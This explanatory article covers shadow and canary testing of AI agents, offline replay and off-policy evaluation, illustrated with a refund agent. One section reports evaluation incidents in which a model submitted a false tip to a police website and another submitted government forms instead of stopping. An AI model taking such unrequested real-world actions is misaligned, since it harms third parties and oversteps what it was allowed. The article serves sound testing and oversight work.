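# Testing AI agents with shadow and canary traffic before they are allowed to act

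## Agents, live systems and actions that cannot be undone

Shadow testing and canary testing both try a new version of a program on real requests before it takes over the work. In a shadow test, the new version receives copies of incoming requests, and only the people running the test see its answers. In a canary test, it handles a small share of the requests itself, and real users receive its answers. Software teams used both methods on websites and databases long before there were products built on language models. AI agents are harder to test this way because they can issue refunds, change customer records or restart servers, and some of those actions cannot be fully undone.

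An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition. For testing, the most useful distinction is the one between agents and workflows in an older Anthropic guide, *Building effective agents*. A programmer fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, whereas in an agent the model picks the next step itself. A tester can therefore list every route through a workflow but not through an agent, which may take different routes on two runs of the same request.

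### The agent loop

A program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to another system that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. As Temporal's tutorial *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling* explains, the program then runs the tool. It adds the result to the text the model has seen so far and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

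In this loop, the model only produces text and separate software turns that text into an action, so a tester can stop a call before it runs. Each result also feeds the next decision. Anthropic calls these results the agent's "ground truth" about its progress, and warns that errors can compound. If the first lookup returns the wrong record, every later step may be sensible but still concern the wrong customer.

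A dependency is the system that a tool call reaches, such as a database, an outside payment service or a server that controls permissions. A side effect is any lasting change that the call makes outside the agent. Paying out money has a side effect, while reading an order normally has none that matters, though some reads leave traces.

The last term, action path, means the tool an agent uses for one kind of action, together with the permissions attached to that tool and the system it changes. Two agents can share a refund tool but have different action paths if one may refund any amount and the other must ask a supervisor above $50.

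### A refund agent and its four calls

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for their money back, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and emails the customer to confirm it.

| Call | Dependency | Reads or writes | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Order database | Reads | Nothing to undo |
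| Check the refund policy | Policy documents | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Issue the refund | Payment provider | Writes | Sometimes, for a short time |
| Email the customer | Mail service | Writes | No |

The incumbent is whoever or whatever already does this work, such as support staff, an ordinary program or an earlier version of the agent. The candidate is the agent version under test.

Undoing a refund can mean canceling it, reversing it or charging the customer again. According to *Refund and cancel payments*, from the payment company Stripe, a merchant has 30 minutes to cancel an eligible card refund, and a person has to do it in Stripe's web dashboard. A program can cancel only a refund that is still waiting for the customer to do something, according to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, and ordinary card refunds never enter that state. So an agent that refunds the wrong card cannot reverse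 its mistake, even if it notices a second later. Checkout.com, another payment company, does not allow cancellation at all, according to its help page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*. Its support staff may be able to reverse a refund. If they can't, the merchant can charge the customer's card again after telling the customer, who then sees both the refund and the new charge.

Email is harder to undo. Outlook users can recall a message only if the sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organization and the recipient has not yet opened it. A shop's customers are outside its organization, so the shop cannot use this feature to recall an email to them.

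Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls made through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call in isolation, and nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in a session. At a refund desk, by contrast, two of the agent's four calls are writes, and both are hard or impossible to undo.

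The payment system may not catch a mistake either. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk very similar to this one, whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any money moves. The refund tool pays out whether or not the agent made the check, "exactly as a real payments API would". Skipping the check does no visible harm when the customer is due a full refund, but when the shop should have kept a restocking fee, the customer gets too much.

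In both situations Mohammadi kept the final reply identical to the one from a correct run. A mid-sized language model that read only the request and the reply therefore flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they were based on. When told to check every step, the same model caught all 200 of the faults that left the reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. Mohammadi planted these faults, one per run, and a real agent's mistakes will be messier. But whatever the mistakes look like, a tester who keeps only the replies has no record of what happened on the refund's action path.

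A developer can also add the missing check to the action path. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. Before the return goes through, a rule compares the proposed payment method with the order's payment history, finds that the customer originally paid by gift card, and sends the call back for revision. The agent explains the constraint, the customer reluctantly agrees, and the second attempt passes. The model and the tool are the same on both attempts. The rule stopped the first one, and it is as much a part of the action path as the tool is.

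### Why a test environment misleads

Developers usually start by testing an agent somewhere harmless. Anthropic recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, a copy of the system in which actions have no real effects. Researchers also test agents in simulations, such as *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for support agents that simulates a shop and an airline. The agent can read or change the database only through tool calls, a second language model plays the customer, and the scoring compares the agent's changes with a known correct answer. In one retail task, the agent passes only if it makes a single change, returning a particular item for a refund to a particular credit card, and tells the customer two specific amounts.

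Testing an agent on prepared records is a good way to find out whether it can follow a refund policy at all, but a poor guide to what it will do in a real shop. The first reason is the data. Somebody wrote the test records to be consistent, or copied them from the live system months ago and cleaned them up. GitHub's 2016 *Scientist* announcement explains why this matters. The company had to rewrite the permissions code that controls who can see which repository, and its engineers did not trust their tests to prove the new code right. They reasoned that software has bugs, so "given enough time and volume, your data will have bugs, too". Users get used to whatever the old system does with bad records and come to regard that as correct. A developer who does not know that the bad records exist will not write a test for them. GitHub concluded that production data was the only true test of whether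 the new code matched the old.

For a refund agent, such a record might be an order with two payment entries left over from a database migration, or a delivery date earlier than the purchase. Live conversations are untidy too. *CARE* (2026) describes a production support conversation in which a customer complained of a charge for an order that never received confirmation. The customer named a merchant, but the agent looked up an order from a different one, delivered three days earlier, and reported that it had no refund on record. When the agent displayed this order, the customer confirmed it. The conversation was then transferred to a human, and nobody had checked the order the customer was asking about. Few test authors would think to write a customer who agrees to the wrong order. Simulated customers do not solve this problem. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench, finds them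 unreliable substitutes for human users.

Services in a test environment also tend to be faster than live ones, because only the tester is using them. If a stand-in always answers within a few milliseconds, the agent never times out and retries, which might make it pay twice. Even a payment company's own sandbox differs from its live system. In Stripe's sandboxes, no real money moves and pending refunds never expire, so a candidate tested there never has to handle an expired refund.

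Test accounts usually have too much access, often because developers do not want missing permissions to hold up their work. The candidate then passes its tests without being refused access, and when production refuses its third call, it has never had to handle a refusal. It is worse when the candidate reads another customer's order in the test environment. Nobody has set up the rule against it there, so testers see only a successful lookup.

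Cloud providers formally recommend shadow testing. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends testing single components, then their connections, then whole tasks, with shadow tests on real traffic as the fourth and top layer. It lists testing only in isolated environments as a common mistake. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found that controlled evaluations were common, but that there was much less evidence from sustained operation.

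### Real systems can come to harm

Realistic tests need real systems, which a candidate can damage during the test. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who first learned of it when Anthropic told them in October.

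In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The test apparently relied on the model to stop itself, which is a weak safeguard when the model's behavior is what is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Still, Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the company cut all its internal evaluations off from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents. This protects other people's websites, but for now those evaluations cannot show how a model behaves on a live one.

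### Traffic share and enabled actions

An operator can separately control how much real traffic the candidate agent sees and which of its actions take effect. Treating "live" as a single switch, off during testing and on afterwards, makes the dilemma look worse than it is.

Both the traffic setting and the action setting have precedents. For traffic, Ge and colleagues describe how the team behind Claude Research, a system of cooperating search agents, handled updates. Because a new release could arrive while agents were in the middle of a long task, the team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifted traffic across. For actions, Anthropic judged that 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

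| Method | Traffic the candidate sees | Actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Recorded requests and recorded tool results | None |
| Shadow traffic | Copies of live requests, up to all of them | None |
| Canary traffic | A small share of live requests, which it handles itself | Its answers to users, plus any action path the operator has enabled |

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a day. In a full shadow test, the candidate processes all 10,000 but its decisions trigger no payments. This requires running a second agent alongside the incumbent. In a 1% canary with refunds switched off, 100 customers a day read the candidate's messages, while staff decide the refunds. Switching refunds on at the same 1% allows the candidate to make up to 100 payments a day that the shop may be unable to recover. Going from 1% to 5% with refunds still off exposes five times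 as many customers to badly worded or mistaken messages, but the candidate still can't make a wrong payment.

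## What shadow traffic is and how it runs for an agent

In a shadow test, the candidate agent works on copies of real requests while the current system handles the originals. None of the candidate's answers or actions take effect. A test on invented requests is not a shadow test, even if the requests are realistic.

### Running old and new code side by side

GitHub built a code library called Scientist to compare two versions of a piece of code. A developer wraps the old and new versions in an "experiment". Whenever the live site reaches that point, the library runs both versions in random order, compares their results, and records any difference and how long each version took. It then returns the old version's result. If the new version crashes, the library records the crash and hides it from the rest of the program. If both versions fail with the same error, that counts as a match, because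 the aim is to reproduce the old behavior.

GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes such an experiment on the code behind the site's Merge button, which combines two versions of a project's files. The engineers first ran it on 1% of requests to catch crashes and obvious errors, then raised the share to find rarer ones. In most of the early mismatches, the old code had timed out and the new code had finished. The rest were caused by the test itself, which ran the two versions of the code one after the other. Each version stamped its result with the current time, so the timestamps differed when a merge was slow. The engineers fixed this by giving both versions the same timestamp.

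Some later mismatches came from bugs in the old code. One file with 768 conflicts had gone through as a clean merge because the old script reported the number of conflicts through a channel that only holds values up to 255. The count wrapped around to zero at every multiple of 256, and 768 is three times 256. A mismatch shows only that two versions differ, and the old one may be wrong. After four days of fixes, the experiment ran on every merge for 24 hours without a mismatch.

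GitHub uses Scientist only on reads, because a candidate that writes to the same database as the old code, or clears a cache they share, changes what real users get. The merge experiment was a slight exception. In the published code, the new version writes a commit (Git's record of a change) to the repository's storage without attaching it to any branch. That does little harm, but a refund agent has no equally harmless way to make a payment.

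### Copying traffic to a second system

Traffic teeing applies the same idea to whole systems. As Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it, an operator sends each request to both the production system and a system in the test environment. The production system answers the user, and the operator discards the test system's responses, perhaps after comparing them with the production system's.

Copied traffic can distort what the operator measures. Suppose both systems share a cache, a store of recent results that saves looking them up again. The production system looks up an order and stores the result in the cache. A moment later the second system needs the same order and reads it from the cache, so it seems faster than it will be when it runs alone.

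Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a shadowing platform for its database queries because invented data in a staging environment was not a reliable enough test. Its customers can send data in any structure, so its engineers could not predict every odd case. McGovern, Zvorygin and colleagues explain in *Three internal tools Datadog built with AI that improved developer experience* that the platform duplicates requests and runs the copies through production services with read-only access. A team can alter the copy, for example by switching on an experimental feature, and see on a dashboard where the results differ from the original. The altered copy also continues through later services, so the team can spot effects on systems it did not change.

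In all these systems, one request produces one response, whereas an agent may need to hear from the user halfway through its work.

### The machinery for an agent

When the message about the broken kettle arrives, the shop's software sends it to the incumbent as usual and puts a copy in a queue for the candidate. The copy should include everything the incumbent had at that moment, such as earlier messages, the customer's account and any photos. It should also include the time of arrival, for the same reason as in GitHub's merge experiment. Without that time, a candidate that runs an hour later, just after midnight, may treat the customer's 30-day return period as expired.

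The candidate runs outside the user's path, so the customer never waits for it. Scientist, by contrast, runs both versions before returning a result, and GitHub warns that this slows the site down. That may be acceptable for a fast piece of code, but an agent may call a model and several tools before it has an answer. The incumbent's reply has to go out whether the candidate has finished, stalled or crashed. Running a second agent in parallel also costs money, as AWS notes of shadow tests.

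Each of the candidate's tool calls goes to an interceptor, a component between the agent and its tools. The interceptor passes the order lookup to the real database (a live read), but it blocks the refund and returns an invented or dry-run result (a simulated write). It has to be separate from the model because a tester cannot rely on the model to stop itself.

The shop logs both runs under one identifier so that a tester can compare the incumbent's steps with the candidate's. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to giving automated workflows more freedom in stages, advises saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, instead of reconstructing it from logs afterward. It also recommends recording who made each later correction and whether that was a person or a program, since some edits are poor evidence of the right answer. A supervisor who reverses a refund after reading the case provides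 better evidence than a script that closes old tickets every night.

The shop can make the comparison after the case is closed, when it may know more than it did at the start. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) gives an example from software that chooses between outside service providers. In shadow mode, a new decision engine computed which provider it would have picked while traffic kept its existing route. Operators could check its choices against known periods of poor service. In two incidents, the old rules kept sending traffic to provider A, which was failing, when the engine recommended provider B. No traffic moved to B on the engine's advice, so these records do not show how well B would have handled it.

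### Next-step shadowing

In next-step shadowing, the candidate receives the incumbent's history up to a given step and proposes one action. The tester records the proposal without executing it and moves on to the next step, where the history again contains only what the incumbent did.

Suppose an employee handles the kettle case. She looks up the order, checks the refund policy and asks the customer for a photo of the damage. When the photo arrives, she refunds $45 and sends a confirmation. The candidate gets five chances to propose an action:

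| True history so far | Employee's next action | Candidate's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a refund | Look up the order | Look up the order |
| Order found | Check the policy | Check the policy |
| Policy read | Ask for a photo | Refund $45 |
| Photo received | Refund $45 | Refund $45 |
| Refund made | Email the customer | Email the customer |

The candidate agrees with the employee at four of the five points, but at the third it would have issued a refund without any evidence of damage. Its refund at the fourth point is correct only because the employee had asked for the photo.

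Engineers use the same arrangement for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it for controllers that route traffic through communication networks. The learned controller proposes an action, the production controller acts, and the system logs both. A separate model then predicts the cost of each action and takes the difference:

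$$\Delta = \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{learned}}) - \hat{C}(s, a_{\text{production}})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the network, $a$ is an action and $\hat{C}$ is its predicted cost. A positive $\Delta$ means the learned controller's action is predicted to be riskier. Bista recommends staying in shadow mode until this score is stable across different traffic patterns and link failures. The formula relies on predictions because the log contains only what happened after the production controller's action. The refund test has the same gap, since customers never respond to proposals that the tester discards.

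Plain, which sells customer-support software, offers a form of next-step shadowing called test mode, in which each step is a whole reply. When a customer writes, Plain's agent adds a private entry to the conversation with the reply or question it would have sent, or its reason for handing the case to a person. It continues after an employee replies, so its next draft follows from the employee's reply rather than its own draft. It stops adding entries to a conversation once it would have handed the case over.

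A candidate may behave differently when it continues another model's conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured part of this effect at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. From these responses they estimated how often the new model would misbehave after release, then compared the estimates with what happened. The test ran offline, but the newer model continued another model's history, as a candidate does in next-step shadowing.

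Williams and colleagues' worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and production. With a perfectly matched environment, using an older model's conversations would have put the worst estimate off by a factor of only about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. That is encouraging for judging single replies, but the study graded only the final response in each conversation, for 20 kinds of misbehavior such as disallowed content. The results do not show whether an agent that makes a poor choice early on will still get the refund right.

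### Free-running shadowing

In free-running shadowing, the candidate starts from the customer's request and follows its own path, with live reads and simulated writes. In the kettle case, the candidate looks up the order, reads the policy and tries to issue a $45 refund. The interceptor records and blocks the refund but reports success to the candidate. The candidate then writes a confirmation email, which the interceptor also blocks. The tester now has a complete run in which the candidate chose to refund the customer without asking for a photo.

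Free running also lets a tester see errors compound. For example, the candidate might look up the wrong one of a customer's two orders and then refund it. In next-step shadowing, the candidate would receive the correct order at the second step, so the tester would see one bad lookup followed by four sensible proposals.

But the candidate reads the same live records that the incumbent is changing. If the employee refunds the kettle while the candidate is still reading the policy, the candidate's next lookup will show a refund it did not make. It may then reasonably tell the customer that the money is on its way. A tester who reads only this reply might think the candidate had failed to issue a refund. The order database has distorted the test much as the shared cache did in Google's example. Giving the candidate a snapshot of the order from when the request arrived avoids the problem, but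 the lookup is then no longer a live read.

The candidate's simulated refund never appears in the real order record. Letting the candidate's writes through would fix that, but Williams and colleagues point out that the test could then cause the damage it is supposed to predict.

### The missing user

The free-running kettle case was easy because the candidate never needed another message from the customer. Suppose instead that its first reply asks whether the customer would prefer a replacement. The customer sees only the employee's request for a photo, and sends one. The photo does not answer the candidate's question, so the candidate has no customer reply with which to continue its conversation.

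This happens at the first reply that differs in substance. If the candidate also asks for a photo but words the request differently, the customer's answer still fits. A person or another model has to decide whether the two replies are close enough for the run to continue. If they aren't, the tester can stop the run, simulate the customer, or return to the true history.

Stopping keeps invented customer messages out of the record, but the run may end before the candidate reaches any action worth testing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) collected about 97,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. The average chat had 20 turns, alternating between the customer and the support worker. A run that stopped after one reply would cover about a tenth of the support worker's side of such a chat. The runs that reached a refund would tend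 to be simple ones, in which the customer gave every detail at the start.

Alternatively, a second language model can play the customer from that point on. This lets the run finish, but simulated customers tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the simulators. The simulators tended to give all their information at once and complained less when things went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of the human ones. Real customers may be even harder to deal with than the people in the study, who were paid to play a part.

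The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent succeeded on 67.0% of retail tasks with one simulator and 75.9% with another. A shop that tests two candidates with different simulators could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in the agent.

Training a simulator on real support chats helps, mostly over short stretches. Veyret and colleagues trained several small models this way, then trained a classifier to tell simulated text from real text. When the best model wrote one customer message in a real conversation, the classifier was right 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When the models simulated whole conversations, it was right at least 97.7% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the support worker's messages, which were also simulated in the whole conversations. Human judges also rated the best simulator's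 conversations almost as realistic as real ones. Still, these results suggest that simulating one missing reply is safer than simulating the rest of a conversation.

In a shadow test, the simulator can also use what the real customer told the employee, including that the kettle's handle had snapped and that the customer had a photo. Its response to an offer of a replacement is still a guess at what this customer would have said.

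Some test systems simulate the tools as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one in which the model that plays the customer also answers the agent's tool calls, with invented data that fits the conversation. The agent can complete its task without touching production data, but the test uses no shadow traffic and cannot reveal a problem in the real order database.

The tester can also replace each of the candidate's replies with the one the employee actually sent, as Plain's test mode does. In the kettle case, the tester records the candidate's question about a replacement, then puts the employee's request for a photo in its place. The candidate continues from the customer's real answer. Every customer message is genuine and the conversation stays coherent, but the candidate's mistakes never affect later messages. If four unnecessary questions from the candidate would have annoyed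 the customer, the tester sees only four separate odd replies.

For a refund desk, a good compromise is to let the candidate run freely between customer messages and reset it to the real history whenever the customer writes again. Mistakes in tool use can then build on each other within a turn, and the test doesn't need a simulated customer. An agent that restarts servers has a similar problem, even though it may have no user. After a simulated restart, the next live read will show the real server still in its old state.

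### Staging, artificial load, blue/green deployment and A/B tests

Several other ways of testing or releasing software resemble shadowing. They differ mainly in where the requests come from and who receives the new version's answers.

| Method | Requests | Who gets the new version's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | Copies of live requests | Testers |
| Staging tests | Usually prepared by testers | Testers |
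| Artificial load | Generated by a program | Testers |
| Blue/green deployment | All live requests after the switch | All users |
| A/B test | A share of live requests | Users in one group |

A staging environment is a separate system set up to resemble production. An operator can send copied traffic to it, as in Google's description of teeing, but the candidate then reads staging data. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives three reasons to keep large tests away from live tools: limits on how often a program may call them, the risk of unintended changes to customer data, and the frequent lack of an isolated test environment. The benchmark instead uses simulated versions of 281 tools from a production catalogue.

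Artificial load can exercise a lot of code, but Google warns that it reproduces the state of a real system poorly. It can also cause harm. For example, artificial requests to a billing system might lead card companies to charge real customers.

In a blue/green deployment, an operator keeps two full copies of a system, one serving users and one standing by with the new release. The operator moves traffic to the new copy and can quickly move it back if something goes wrong. For a refund agent, moving traffic back would stop further mistakes but would not recover money already paid.

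An A/B test gives different groups of users different versions and compares the results. Bista calls shadow mode passive and A/B testing active, because the new version handles real cases only in an A/B test. Google's guide describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, and notes that an answer from the new version can change what the user asks for next. A shadow test cannot capture this reaction.

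### Other uses of "shadow"

Some documentation uses "shadow" differently. In GitHub's guide to automated workflows, "shadow evaluation" means making real writes to a disposable target outside production, such as a temporary repository, to check that the writes work, including permissions and simultaneous updates. GitHub calls previewing proposed writes without making them "staged" mode, which is closer to what AWS calls a shadow test.

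*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that trains in "shadow mode" beside an existing controller but also takes control where it seems likely to do better. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies the term in its usual sense to high-risk uses of language models. The model runs alongside existing work, and at first people record its outputs without acting on them.

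Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* describes a support product that never sends its agent's drafts to customers by itself. It shows them to the employee handling the case, who can insert a draft into the reply, edit it and send it. This is convenient for collecting opinions on the drafts, but it weakens any later comparison between the drafts and the employees' replies. If an employee inserts a draft and sends it with a mistake still in it, the draft and the reply will match on that mistake in the log.

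## Why offline replay and live evaluation answer different questions

A shop that has kept its support logs can use offline replay to test a candidate without touching its live systems. Each time the candidate calls a tool, the test software returns the result stored in the log. The test is cheap, and the shop can repeat it as often as it likes. But if the candidate makes a call that is not in the log, the software has no stored result to return.

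### Three questions about one refund

At the third step of the kettle case, the employee asked for a photo, while the candidate proposed a $45 refund. A tester might first ask what the candidate would do next, given this history. The log is enough to answer that question, as it is in next-step shadowing.

The tester might also ask where the candidate would end up if it continued on its own path instead of being returned to the employee's. The log contains no refund at this point, so it has no result to give the candidate. Something else, such as an interceptor or a restored copy of the shop's systems, has to answer the new call.

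The last question is what the candidate's actions would cause. It may refund a kettle that was never broken, and the customer may learn that this shop gives refunds without asking questions. In general, testers can discover such effects only by letting some actions take effect. They can sometimes use logs instead, but only under conditions that a refund desk rarely meets.

| Question | Methods that can answer it | What they leave out |
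|---|---|---|
| What would the candidate do next? | Offline replay, next-step shadowing | Everything after that action |
| Where would its own path lead? | Free-running shadowing, runs in a restored copy | Real effects of its writes, real replies from users |
| What would its actions cause? | Canary traffic, logs of randomized decisions | Cases too rare to occur during the test |

Mixing up such questions can make sound results seem to contradict each other. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reviews studies of skills, stored instructions that an agent can load when needed. In one study, agents did better on tasks where they retrieved a skill than on tasks where they didn't. But on the tasks where they retrieved one, they did worse than the same agents with skills switched off. Both results can be true because the agents chose when to retrieve a skill, and the two groups of tasks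 differed in difficulty.

### How quickly a run leaves the log

Suppose the candidate has the same probability $p$ of matching the logged action at every step, whatever happened before. The probability that it is still on the logged path after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{still on the path}) = p^n$$

A candidate that matches the logged action at each step with probability $p = 0.9$ stays on the logged path for five steps 59% of the time, ten steps 35% of the time, and 50 steps 0.5% of the time. Even with $p = 0.99$, it stays on the path for 50 steps only 61% of the time.

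Real steps are not independent, so the formula is usually too pessimistic. If the candidate matches every step in the simple half of the cases and 80% of steps in the harder half, the average is still 90%, but 55% of all runs stay on the path for ten steps. The runs that leave the path all come from the harder half, so a tester who scores only complete matches will mostly be scoring simple cases.

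The value of $p$ also depends on what counts as a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, the values passed to them and the results they return. Two runs at the refund desk could call the same tools in the same order, yet one could pay $45 and the other $54. Comparing tool names would miss this difference. Comparing exact text would catch it, but would also flag two calls that list the same values in a different order.

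Next-step replay avoids the problem by returning the candidate to the log after every step, but the history then lacks the notes and reasoning the candidate would have produced. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, proposes a partial remedy. The test keeps the candidate's own reasoning in the history when its action exactly matches the logged one, and uses the logged version otherwise.

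### Estimating results from logged decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made one way to estimate how well another way would have worked. There is a neat solution for single decisions. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) wanted to know how often visitors to Yahoo's front page would click if a new program chose the lead article. The log shows whether a visitor clicked on the displayed article, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

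For some visitors, Yahoo had chosen the article at random from a pool of about 20. The replay method runs the new program on these visits one by one and compares its choice with the article Yahoo showed. The tester keeps the visits where the two match, whether or not the visitor clicked, and discards the rest. The new program's estimated click rate is the share of the remaining visits in which the visitor clicked.

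With $K$ articles to choose from, every visit has a 1 in $K$ chance of a match, no matter how likely the visitor is to click. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and Li and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. With 20 articles, the method discards about 95% of the log, but Yahoo still had enough data because it had logged about 40 million events over ten days. The estimated click rates were very close to those measured when a live program served the same choices to other visitors.

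The method fails if the logged choices were not random. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds and 100 of the claims are false. An experienced employee immediately refunds 850, of which only 5 are false, and asks the other 150 customers for evidence. The candidate would refund all 1,000. If the tester keeps only the cases where the two agree, the candidate appears to pay false claims 0.6% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The candidate looks careful because the employee's judgment selected the cases. If the shop had flipped a coin for every claim, about 500 cases would match, about 50 of them would be false, and the estimate would be about 10%.

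A shop won't decide refunds at random, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly random choices may be too much to ask where mistakes are serious. Their method also works when choices are random but not equally likely, though it then needs more data. A refund desk could randomize decisions where either choice is acceptable, such as whether to offer a refund or a replacement first for a cheap item, but the resulting data wouldn't cover claims the shop should refuse.

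Even with random logs, replay can give misleading results if the candidate learns during the test while conditions change. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that a news article stays active for a few hours to two days and gets fewer clicks as it ages. Because replay discards most visits, the candidate has far fewer chances to learn about an article before it disappears. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra visits concern different articles.

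### Why the estimates collapse over many steps

For runs of several steps, researchers commonly use importance sampling. Each logged run gets a weight, which is larger if the candidate would have been more likely than the incumbent to take the same actions:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{candidate}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{incumbent}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

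$R_i$ is the result of logged run $i$, for example 1 for a correct refund and 0 for a wrong one. The run has $H$ steps, $a_{i,t}$ is the action at step $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is the history before it. Each $\pi$ is the probability that the candidate or the incumbent takes that action. If the run is one uniformly random choice among $K$ articles and the candidate is deterministic, the weight is $K$ when the candidate's choice matches the logged one and 0 otherwise. This is equivalent to keeping only the matches, as in the Yahoo method.

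A run's weight is the product of the weights for its individual actions, which makes the estimate unreliable for long runs. If the candidate is 0.8 times as likely as the incumbent to take each of 50 logged actions, the run's weight is $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.000014. If it is 1.25 times as likely to take each action, the weight is about 70,000. A handful of runs can outweigh thousands of others, so the estimate depends on which of those few happen to be in the log.

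*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the curse of horizon. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if every logged choice was random. Suppose the incumbent picks one of four tools at random at each of ten steps, and the candidate always picks a particular one. Only about one logged run in a million would match the candidate's choices at every step.

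Other estimators avoid the long product by weighting individual situation-action pairs. But as *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains, if the incumbent never took an action in some situation, collecting more of its logs need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the employee never pays without a photo, a million more of her cases won't include such a payment. The problem is worse with a language model because its actions are text, and it can write a command that no earlier agent wrote.

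The tester may not be able to calculate the weights. If the incumbent is a person, the log contains no probabilities. For agents, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one log can mix several models, prompts and agent versions, so the incumbent's probabilities are unknown. It proposes training a model on the logs to generate what the candidate would see next. The estimate then depends on how accurate those generated results are.

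### Switching models in the middle of a run

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how much a replay misses in model routing, in which software assigns each step of an agent's work to the cheapest model that can handle it. Developers often test routing software on logs by looking up how each model performed on a task and assuming that this record still applies after the software switches models.

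The test used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair. A model first worked on a problem until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then repeated the recorded commands to rebuild the environment as it was 30% or 70% of the way through the run, and let either the other model or the same model continue. Continuing with the same model was the control, which measured the noise floor, the disagreement that appears even when nobody has changed the agent. The rebuilding worked well, with matching return codes for 99.99% of 11,702 repeated commands.

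The two models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Across six sets of 30 problems, the experiment produced 358 continuations with a switch and 359 controls. The table gives the average share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first differing command. A replay would have the candidate in the right situation only up to that point.

| Switch | Point in the run | Valid after the switch | Valid in the control |
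|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small to large model | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large to small model | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large to small model | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, about three quarters of the runs differed from the original at the first command. The evidence is clearest for switches from the large model to the small one, because only 5.6% of the early controls differed that soon. The small model was much less consistent, and its controls diverged from the original in at least 90% of cases, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the model's choices. A replay of such a model would be unreliable even without a switch.

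However, only exact matches counted. If one model lists the files in a folder and the other lists them with their sizes, the commands don't match, even though neither changes the project. The 3% to 8% therefore probably understates how much of the log a tester could still have used.

In five runs, a switch also changed whether the agent solved the problem, while none of the 359 controls changed. In three of the five, the large model solved a problem that the small one had failed. In the other two, the small model took over and failed a problem that the large one had solved. If switching had no effect, all five changes would fall on the switched runs by chance about 3% of the time. But the five changes came from only three problems, so they are not independent.

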